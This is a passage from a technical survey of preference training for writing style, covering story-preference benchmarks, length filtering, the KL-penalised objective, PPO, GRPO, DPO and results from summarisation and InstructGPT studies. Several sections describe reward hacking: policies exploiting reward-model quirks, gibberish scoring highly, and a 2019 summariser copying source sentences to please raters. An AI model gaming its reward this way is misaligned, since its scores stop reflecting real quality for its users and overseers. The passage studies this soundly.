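*LitBench* provides 2,480 such comparisons from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. The story with more upvotes counts as preferred. Fein and colleagues required at least 10 upvotes for each story and left out pairs whose totals were close. They also kept only pairs in which the winning story was posted later, so that it couldn't have won by being online longer. The test stories date from 2023 onwards, and the training stories are older.

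*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which include poems, advertisements and eulogies. Texts with factual or serious grammatical errors were removed so that only differences of taste would remain, and trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality.

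| Type of model | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench, English | WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pointwise reward models | 78% (best) | 47–63% | 51–56% |
| Generative, verdict only | 78% (best) | – | – |
| Generative, reasons first | 72% | 57–82% | 50–73% |
| AI judges without special training | 58–73% | 46–69% | 42–63% |

The pointwise models do well on LitBench but barely better than chance on WritingPreferenceBench, where they average 52.7%. Training probably explains much of the difference. Fein and colleagues trained their models on votes from the same forum, whereas Ying and colleagues tested four existing reward models without further training. One of the four, AceMath, was built for mathematics, so its poor results on poetry are unsurprising. The average may also be unreliable, because AceMath and an unrelated model have almost identical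 English scores in every genre, which looks like a copying error.

In *Beyond Correctness*, the three generative models that reason before judging averaged about 65% across both languages. The paper emphasises one model's English score of 81.8%, and concludes that judging taste may need explicit reasoning. Reasoning gave the untrained AI judges no consistent advantage. In tests by Li and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model from the RM-R1 family, which includes the model that scored 81.8%, scored 65.1% on LitBench.

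Newer work suggests that how a model learns to reason matters. When Fein and colleagues had their model copy another model's explanations, its accuracy fell. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges trained by reinforcement learning to think before answering predicted Reddit votes on stories more accurately than judges that answered at once. But the judges that answered at once did better when the judges were used to supply rewards for training. The reference model in that second test also answers at once and comes from the same family, which may partly explain the reversal. The result therefore doesn't establish that readers would like the stories trained with the reasoning judges' rewards less.

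### The human ceiling

A model can't be expected to match readers' choices 100% of the time, because readers disagree. The people who compared responses for InstructGPT agreed with one another roughly three times in four, but a model could match a single reader more often than that. Suppose each reader independently picks the generally preferred text 85% of the time. Two readers then agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. A model that always picked the generally preferred text would match a single reader 85% of the time, and the majority of a large crowd almost always.

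LitBench takes its labels from crowd votes and excludes pairs where the vote was close, so 78% accuracy probably leaves considerable room for improvement. How much is unclear, because LitBench reports no rate of agreement between readers. It also acknowledges that people upvote for social reasons as well as literary ones, and no model could work out the social reasons from the text.

WritingPreferenceBench required at least two of three annotators to agree on the better text. This is a weak condition, because two out of three people always agree when there are two texts and no ties. The benchmark also required a gap of at least one point in the ratings, which is more demanding. Some of its labels may still rest on a 2–1 vote, and on those pairs a model can be marked wrong for making the same choice as the third annotator.

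Fein and colleagues also tested their best pointwise reward model on new stories, which is closer to what training requires. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each 64. 46 people in the US and UK compared these pairs, with 10 to 13 readers per pair. They preferred the story the model ranked highest 57% of the time and the one it ranked lowest 41% of the time. The model's rankings therefore matched readers' preferences to some extent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI judge on the Reddit pairs, did no better than chance. Still, the best and worst of 64 should be the easiest pair to tell apart, so either the stories were very alike or much of what the model learned from Reddit votes didn't apply to AI prose.

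### A harder test in 2026

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor benchmark with 1,133 items, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones. Random guessing would pick the preferred story 25% of the time. The best existing model, GPT-4o used as a judge, picked it 66.3% of the time. Several pointwise reward models did worse than guessing, and one scored 14.9%. Xia and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 100,000 story pairs, and it reached 75.0%.

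These figures aren't comparable with those for two-way choices. If the strengths in the Bradley-Terry formula also governed a choice among four, and the three rivals were equal to one another, 66.3% would correspond to about 86% against a single rival, far better than any untrained judge managed on LitBench. The labels may be part of the reason. For 394 of the items, four language models produced the ranking and people then checked it, keeping it when they couldn't decide, which gives an AI judge an advantage.

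For 509 other items, a person wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the three rejected ones. Existing reward models did much worse on these items because they tended to favour the machine-written stories. A developer who trained a model on such scores would teach it to write less like the human stories that annotators had confirmed as best.

*UniCreative* reports 80.7% agreement for its pairwise generative model. The benchmark appears to be LitBench, because the paper's figures for other models match those reported for LitBench. If so, the best result on LitBench rose by less than three percentage points between 2025 and April 2026.

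### Keeping length out of the score

A reward model lowers its loss by using any feature that predicts the raters' choices, and length is one of the easiest to use. In *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to his book on RLHF, Lambert notes that users often like longer answers, which can seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. He groups length with heavy formatting, emojis and bulleted lists under the name "chattiness".

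In Fein and colleagues' data, the preferred story was the longer one in 65.25% of pairs, so a program that always picked the longer story would have been right that often. To stop length from predicting preference, they sorted the pairs by difference in length and discarded some until, for each size of difference, the longer story won about as often as it lost. For example, if the winner is about 200 words longer in 650 pairs and about 200 words shorter in 350, dropping 300 of the 650 leaves 350 of each, and the program's accuracy falls to 50%.

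They then checked whether the filtering was worth the lost data. A small reward model trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length filter levelled off at 70% on the balanced test and strongly favoured the longer story in most cases. The same model trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs did better.

A developer can treat emojis the same way by counting them in both responses and dropping pairs until the response with more emojis wins half the time. The filter works for any feature that a program can count. However, some readers do like a longer story or a cheerful emoji, and the filtered data no longer reflect that preference. WritingPreferenceBench also screened out pairs with large differences in length, but the preferred English texts still varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so length may still help predict which text was preferred.

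Filtering can only remove the clues someone has thought of. Xia and colleagues first trained their story model with human stories as the preferred texts and AI stories as the rejected ones. Its accuracy was below 30%, barely above guessing, probably because it had learned to recognise superficial marks of human prose instead of good storytelling. They then had language models write both stories in such pairs, with the human continuation as a guide for one of them, which removed the obvious difference between human and AI prose. Even so, the stories that the finished model selected had more extreme variation in sentence length than the preferred stories in the benchmark. Xia and colleagues suspect that the model had come to treat uneven sentence lengths, which are typical of human writing, as a sign of quality.

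## How does the score change the model?

A quirk in a reward model does more damage once a policy trains against it. If the reward model gives uneven sentences higher scores, a policy trained only to raise the score will write more and more unevenly. Developers therefore train the policy for a high reward while penalising any movement away from the reference model.

### The reward and the penalty

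For each prompt, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The average covers the responses that the policy itself writes, so a response counts in proportion to how often the policy produces it. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's:

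KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all responses y of π(y) × log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The drift is 0 if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. The developer chooses β, the number of points subtracted from the reward for each unit of drift.

In practice, the training program takes each response the policy writes and subtracts β × log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] from its score. The program gets π_ref(y) by feeding the policy's text to the reference model and reading off the probability. As Hugging Face points out, the reference model doesn't write a response of its own. A response loses points if the policy is more likely to write it than the reference model is, and gains points if the policy is less likely to.

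*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model learned from comparisons of text similar to the reference model's, so its scores are most reliable for such text. If training moves the model further from that text, it can produce gibberish that still gets a high score, according to Hugging Face. Second, the penalty preserves variety, because without it the best policy would give the single highest-scoring response every time.

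The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes, but it doesn't correct them. Under heavy optimisation, the text can get worse while the score is still rising.

### Three notes to the same colleague

This objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy, π*, gives each response the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the response's reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term. The objective becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below 0, so the objective is largest when the policy equals π*.

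Suppose the reference model can write only three condolence notes. It writes a stiff one with probability 0.6, a plain one with probability 0.3 and a warm one with probability 0.1. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.72 and e² = 7.39. The results are 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739, which add up to 2.154. Dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities:

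| | Stiff note | Plain note | Warm note | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Best policy, β = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 1.94 |

With β = 0.25, the factors are 1, 54.6 and 2,981, and the warm note almost takes over.

With β = 1, the best policy has an average reward of 1.06 and a KL divergence of 0.30, so the objective is about 0.77. Staying at the reference model would give 0.50. Always writing the warm note would get the full reward of 2, but the penalty would be log 10, or 2.30, leaving −0.30. At the optimum, each of the three notes has the same score after the deduction, 0.77, so moving probability from one to another would not raise the objective.

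Because the formula multiplies the reference probabilities, a response that the reference model would never write keeps a probability of 0, whatever its reward. Training of this kind mostly makes some responses that the model could already produce more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) found a similar pattern in a model trained for mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the most common answer among many attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not improve.

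Rafailov and colleagues also proved that adding the same number to every reward for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores, and this objective depends only on those differences. Their size matters because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β that suits one reward model may be far too weak for another.

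A developer can't apply the formula directly to a real model, because Z is a sum with a term for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, calls computing Z intractable. The formula also assumes that each response's probability can change independently. In a real network, the same parameters produce every probability, so training the model to write warmer condolence notes may also make its letters to the bank warmer.

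### One score for every word

Training therefore has to approach the optimum by many small changes to the parameters. In SFT, a program can calculate how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss. This calculation doesn't work directly for the reward, because the policy draws its words at random and a slight change in the parameters usually leaves those words and their score unchanged.

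The policy gradient method works instead with the probability of the response that happened to come up, which does change smoothly:

change in parameters ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(response)

The gradient is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the response more probable. The advantage is the reward minus the average reward the policy gets for that prompt. Training therefore makes a note more probable if it scores above the average and less probable if it scores below. Without the subtraction, a reward model whose scores all lie between 5 and 9 would cause training to reinforce every note the policy wrote, including the bad ones. Training would still favour the better notes in the long run, but learning would be much noisier.

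The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the same advantage multiplies the gradient of every token's log probability. If the reward model gives the warm note a high score despite its offer of dinner, the words of the offer become more probable along with the rest. This error shrinks only over many samples, as similar notes without the offer score higher.

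Supervised fine-tuning is a special case of the same update. It multiplies every token's gradient by 1, while reinforcement learning multiplies it by a number that depends on the reward and can be negative (*DeepSeekMath*).

For the three notes, the average reward at the start is 0.5, so the advantages are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The warm note has the largest advantage but comes up in only one draw out of ten. Averaged over many draws, the push toward it (0.1 × 1.5) equals the push toward the plain note (0.3 × 0.5). A batch of ten draws has a 35% chance of not including the warm note, in which case the policy can't learn from that note's reward.

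### PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the version of the policy gradient that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for simulated robots and Atari games. Hugging Face thought its relative maturity made it a good choice for language models. One round goes as follows:

1. The program saves a copy of the current policy, and this copy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
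2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. A value model reads the prompt and the response so far, and predicts the reward still to come. Comparing its predictions with what follows gives every token its own advantage.
4. The program updates the policy on the batch several times, with a limit on how far each token's probability can profitably move.
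5. It also updates the value model to predict the rewards better, then starts again with fresh responses.

The value model reduces the problem of giving every word the same score. Suppose a note opens with "I'm so sorry about your dad", and the value model predicts a final score of 1.5. The next sentence is "Anyway, are the slides done?", and the prediction drops to 0.2. In the simplest version, each token's advantage is the change it causes in the prediction, so the advantages of the tokens in the second sentence add up to −1.3, and the opening isn't penalized for them. Schulman and colleagues also count the changes caused by later tokens, with less weight on those further ahead. The method depends on accurate predictions, which are difficult to make if the reward arrives only at the end.

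The limit in step 4 is known as clipping. For each token, the program divides its probability under the updated policy by its probability under the saved copy. Call this ratio ρ and the token's advantage A. PPO then maximises the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. If the saved copy gave "dad" a probability of 0.10 and its advantage is positive, raising the probability beyond 0.12 brings no further gain in this round. If the advantage is negative, the gain stops at 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided. When updates for other tokens have pushed a good token down to 0.07, PPO still pulls it back up.

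Clipping lets developers safely update the model several times on each batch of responses, which is useful because writing and scoring responses is slow. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated updates without a limit often wrecked the policy. They tested seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit, though one task's very bad score brought the second average below zero. The versions that used a KL penalty instead of clipping scored between 0.62 and 0.74. The policies were tiny networks that moved robot joints, so the results are weak evidence about which setting suits a language model.

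Clipping compares the policy with the copy saved at the start of the round. Each round makes a new copy, so changes can compound across rounds. A token whose probability rises by 20% in every round is 6.2 times as probable after ten rounds. Clipping therefore doesn't replace the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

### GRPO

PPO needs a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model, and the value model is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, drops the value model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score takes the place of the value model's prediction:

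advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose four condolence notes score 3, 4, 4 and 5. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Every token of a note gets that note's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, but it usually puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

GRPO saves memory but requires the model to generate more text. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that developers often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others. For *DeepSeekMath*, the policy generated 64 responses to each question, with β set to 0.04. This form of GRPO also loses the value model's ability to attribute a low score to a particular sentence.

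Dividing by the standard deviation may be risky for subjective qualities. If the four notes had scored 4.00, 4.01, 4.01 and 4.02, the advantages would be the same as before, although a hundredth of a point is probably noise in the reward model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, subtract the average without dividing. They also leave out a step in the original GRPO that divides each response's update by its length. They found training less stable with this step, which also weakens the updates from long responses and may bias the policy toward short ones.

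*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) questions the use of a single score, arguing that no one scale stays consistent across dialogue, creative writing and role-play. Its method still uses groups of responses, but it builds the reward from pairwise preferences and adds a separate goal for variety of meaning within the group.

### Picking the best response

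A developer with a reward model can improve responses without changing the policy. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n responses to the user's prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With the three notes and n = 4, the chance that the user gets the warm note rises from 10% to 34%, about the same as for the best policy with β = 1. With n = 16, the chance is 81%.

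Best-of-n needs extra computation for every request, since writing 16 notes takes 16 times as much as writing one. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as computationally impractical even for moderate n. In their dialogue experiment, the benefit levelled off at about 128 responses. They also point out that best-of-n separates the quality of the reward model from the quality of the training algorithm. If the responses the reward model picks from sets of 64 are no better than the ones it rejects, as was nearly the case with Fein and colleagues' AI-written stories, a better training algorithm won't help.

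Rejection sampling followed by SFT moves the extra computation into training. The developer draws several responses to each prompt, keeps the ones that score well and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. NVIDIA used a reward model to select chat examples this way for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. The method needs no value model, clipping or reference model, and any SFT program can run it.

Fine-tuning on selected answers also uses less of the information in the scores. A note that barely won counts as much as one that won easily, and the model never trains on the losers, so nothing directly lowers their probability. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO beat this method on a model of 1.3 billion parameters, even when the selected answers came from the updated policy throughout training. The paper's explanation is that GRPO scales each update by the reward and lowers the probability of bad answers. Those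 answers were selected for correctness, so the result is only indirect evidence about style. But Rafailov and colleagues similarly found, with summaries of Reddit posts, that fine-tuning only on the summary people preferred in each pair did not significantly improve the starting model.

### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on both halves of each comparison but uses no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by turning the exact solution around. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

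r(y) = β × log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β × log Z

So a reward function can be recovered from its best policy. The ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model shows how large the reward was. For the three notes with β = 1, the logarithms of these ratios are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. The gaps between them are exactly 1, the same as the gaps between the rewards.

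The unknown Z would normally make this formula useless. But the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the formula into the Bradley-Terry loss from reward-model training, with the policy in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β × log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

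The DPO loss has the same form as the loss for a reward model, except that the score is β times the logarithm of a probability ratio. This score comes from the policy's own probabilities, so DPO needs no separate reward model. The developer fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without generating or scoring new responses during training.

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implied scores are 0 and the predicted chance that the warm note wins is 50%. With β = 0.1, raising that chance to 73% requires a gap of 1 between the scores, which multiplies the odds of the warm note against the stiff one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The change per token can still be small, because the probability of a note is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If each note has 40 tokens, it is enough to make each token of the warm note about 13% more probable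 and each token of the stiff note about 12% less probable.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Updates are weighted to be largest when the implied scores rank the rejected response higher. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

Because the loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, training can reduce it by making both less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability may go to text that nobody has judged. Earlier researchers added a next-token term for the chosen response partly to prevent this. Lanchantin and colleagues tried the same term on mathematics but saw no benefit, since the chosen responses in their runs hadn't become much less probable.

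DPO did well in its first tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. For the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 rated DPO's output better than human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People comparing the two directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. The evidence from dialogue was weaker, because the only PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues could find for that data did no better than the untrained base model. They used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO matched or beat it.

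### Fresh responses or a fixed set

PPO and GRPO are online methods, which means they train on responses the current policy has just written. Ordinary DPO is offline and trains on a fixed set of comparisons, whose responses may come from an older version of the model or from other models. Offline training is simpler and takes less compute, and it can use human verdicts directly. Online training needs a reward model or an AI judge to score responses as fast as the policy writes them.

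A fixed set of comparisons leaves gaps. If people have compared only the stiff note with the plain one, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of those two notes' probabilities, so it is the same whether the warm note has a probability of 0.01 or 0.9. A larger set can also miss habits that the policy picks up during training. If the policy starts ending every note with a proverb, and no response in the set does so, no comparison will correct it. An online method would score the proverbs as soon as they appeared.

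Lanchantin and colleagues isolated the effect of training on fresh responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses in every run. DPO used the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The DPO runs differed only in which version of the model wrote the responses. The offline run used the starting model, the semi-online runs used a copy renewed every 5 or 10 updates, and the online run used the current policy. They also ran GRPO online.

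AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two sets of open-ended requests, served as the tests, and two versions of GPT-4 judged the responses:

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
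| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved on the starting model, but every run with newer responses did better, on both tests and with both judges. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less than the choice between old and new responses. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO in three columns and lower in the fourth. Training on responses from a copy of the model up to ten updates old worked nearly as well as training on fresh ones in most columns, so the developer can generate and score responses in parallel with training.

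The judges were all language models, so the experiment doesn't show that people would see gains this large. Responses also grew longer during the online and semi-online runs, because the reward model tends to score longer responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues partly countered this by choosing the version of each model with the best reward after adjusting for length, and AlpacaEval's win rates include a similar correction. The prompts were everyday requests of all kinds, and the researchers reported no separate result for style or creative writing.

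Training on chat alone also made the model worse at mathematics. After online DPO on the users' prompts, its accuracy on a standard set of problems fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Adding mathematics problems with a checkable reward to the same run raised accuracy to 57.3%. It also gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 65.6% with GPT-4o as judge, slightly higher than with chat alone.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, found a similar gap with a different Llama model and a different reward model. Online versions of DPO, GRPO and a third method, KTO, won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as the offline versions. They then closed the gap without any fresh responses by making two changes to the offline loss. At regular intervals, they replaced the reference model with the policy from one step earlier. They also divided each token's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference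 model and clipped the result to between 0.22 and 4.48. Replacing the reference model accounted for most of the improvement.

Liu and colleagues explain this with prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge the odds of gambles. They argue that training works best when the responses reflect what people think the model is likely to write, and that fresh responses and clipping both bring training closer to this condition. They took the pattern of misjudgement from experiments with money and did not test whether it holds for text, so their explanation is speculative. A simpler explanation is that updating the reference model during training lets the policy move further from its starting point. Other researchers attribute the advantage of online training to its better coverage of possible responses.

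Whatever the explanation, the modified offline version of GRPO performed as well as the online version. It took about twice as long to run as the original offline version, while online GRPO took more than 12 times as long. But training on responses that the starting model would have been very unlikely to write gave significantly worse results, so a developer can't expect just any collection of comparisons to replace fresh ones.

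### Methods in use

PPO was the default for years, according to Liu and colleagues. By 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues called DPO and GRPO the gold standard. DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-V3 on prompts that included writing and role-play as well as mathematics and code. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* credits this stage with aligning the model more closely with human preferences and improving benchmark scores, especially where SFT data was limited. Meta switched from online DPO to GRPO for training on feedback from live users.

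Developers also combine the methods, as NVIDIA did when it followed selection with reinforcement learning for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. Selection helps the reinforcement learning that follows because the policy starts out producing good responses more often.

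## What has training on human judgements achieved?

Two years after the backflip experiment, OpenAI researchers used the same loop to teach a language model a style. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue short excerpts from books. For each excerpt, a hired rater read four continuations, each about a sentence long, and picked the most "positive and happy" one. In a second experiment, raters picked the most "vividly descriptive" one.

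About 5,000 human choices were enough to train a model for each style. Three raters then compared the trained model with the original on each of 1,024 new excerpts. The majority preferred the trained model 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Models trained on 20,000 choices did hardly any better.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to score highly on an automatic measure of positive sentiment, learned from Amazon reviews. In 77% of comparisons, raters preferred the model trained on human choices, so a measure learned from product reviews is evidently a poor guide to cheerfulness in fiction.

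In one of the published samples, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The original model continues with plain dialogue, such as "May we speak to the police officer, sir?" In all three of the trained model's continuations, a policeman smiles at the visitors. These are cheerful, but a reader might soon find them repetitive. The raters judged only style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

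### Summaries copied from the source

The same researchers collected 60,000 choices for each of two summarisation tasks, one with Reddit posts and one with news articles. The trained models won these shares of comparisons:

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96% | 91% |
| Model fine-tuned on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
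| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

Training produced a 96% win rate against human writers, but a program that copied the first three sentences of the source did even better. The trained models had also learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% of the time for news.

Ziegler and colleagues had told the raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per task from the models trained on the raters' judgements and found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from the models fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Accuracy doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying, which is quick and easy.

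The researchers and the hired raters often disagreed about what was good. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the raters 46% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%. When judging cheerfulness, the researchers agreed with the raters 38% of the time.

Raters from the same company made the choices used for training and judged the results. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", because training rewards a model for exploiting any quirk in how those raters work. The 96% result is good evidence that the model had learned what the raters would pick, but not that it wrote good summaries.

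### Closer work with the raters

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries in 2020 for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and managed the raters much more closely. They wrote detailed instructions, answered the raters' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. They collected comparisons in large batches, because in the earlier project new choices had gone straight into training, sometimes before anyone noticed that a rater was careless. This time the raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

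"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" used 64,832 human comparisons and PPO to train models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on human summaries. The human-written summaries were short ones that Reddit users had added to their own posts, not the work of professional editors.

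The trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Length accounted for about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's lead over a supervised model of the same size. After adjusting for length, the researchers found that raters still preferred its summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Coverage, meaning how much of the important information the summary kept, improved most, but coherence improved too. Raters gave the top overall score to 45% of the larger model's summaries and 23% of the human-written ones. Although the model had trained only on Reddit, it summarised news almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries. It seems to have learned something more general about summaries than the 2019 model, which had learned to copy text in a way that suited its raters.

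### ROUGE against the learned reward

Stiennon and colleagues also compared their reward model with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. When both summaries in a pair came from supervised models, ROUGE picked the one that raters preferred about 57% of the time. For pairs written by the model trained on feedback, its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Choosing the summary to which a supervised model assigned the higher probability did no better on those pairs, while the reward model picked the preferred summary 62% of the time.

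They then tested each measure as an optimization target by using it to select the best of n candidates. As n grew, readers' approval of ROUGE's selections peaked earlier and at a much lower level than their approval of the reward model's.

ROUGE even had one advantage in the test, because it could compare each candidate summary with a human-written one, whereas the reward model was given only the post and the candidate.

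### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended training on human judgements from a single task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. More than half of the requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. About 40 contractors wrote example responses for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, so the total was at least about 200,000.

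In the best-known result, raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's responses in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour.

GPT-3 was often easy to beat. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Much of InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 may therefore come from doing the task at all rather than from better style. The SFT version of GPT-3 is a fairer baseline because it had already learned from the contractors' examples. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons against it, which is the best measure here of what preference training added.

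The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another 73% of the time. To check that the model hadn't learned only their habits, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had supplied none of the data. This group agreed among themselves 77% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors left out of training and 72.4% of those made by contractors included in it, so most of what the reward models learned was common to the group.

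RLHF lowered the model's scores on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), a test of choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". A stronger KL penalty didn't fully repair them, and it lowered the reward. Mixing some next-token training on the original pretraining text into each update worked better. It reduced every loss and took HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, and raters liked the responses as much as before. The model still trailed GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation.

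The computation was cheap. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% as much as GPT-3's pretraining.

### Stories and advice about stories

In January 2026, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba applied the method to fiction. For *Rewarding Creativity*, they trained a generative reward model that analyses two continuations of a story before choosing one. Professional screenwriters had labelled more than 4,000 pairs for it, according to the main text, and agreement between AI models supplied further labels. (An appendix attributes the preference data to AI models, so the human share is unclear.)

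On 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters, the reward model matched the human choice 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 54.1%, which is surprisingly low given that Fein and colleagues' best models of that type reached 78% on Reddit stories.

The researchers then used the reward model to train a story writer with 72 billion parameters. GRPO needs a score for each story, but this reward model only compares pairs. For each prompt, the program therefore picked one of the policy's stories at random as a benchmark and gave every other story +1 if it beat the benchmark and −1 if it lost. Annotators compared the results for 300 new prompts:

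| Opponent of the trained writer | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model after SFT only | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Model trained with the Bradley-Terry reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

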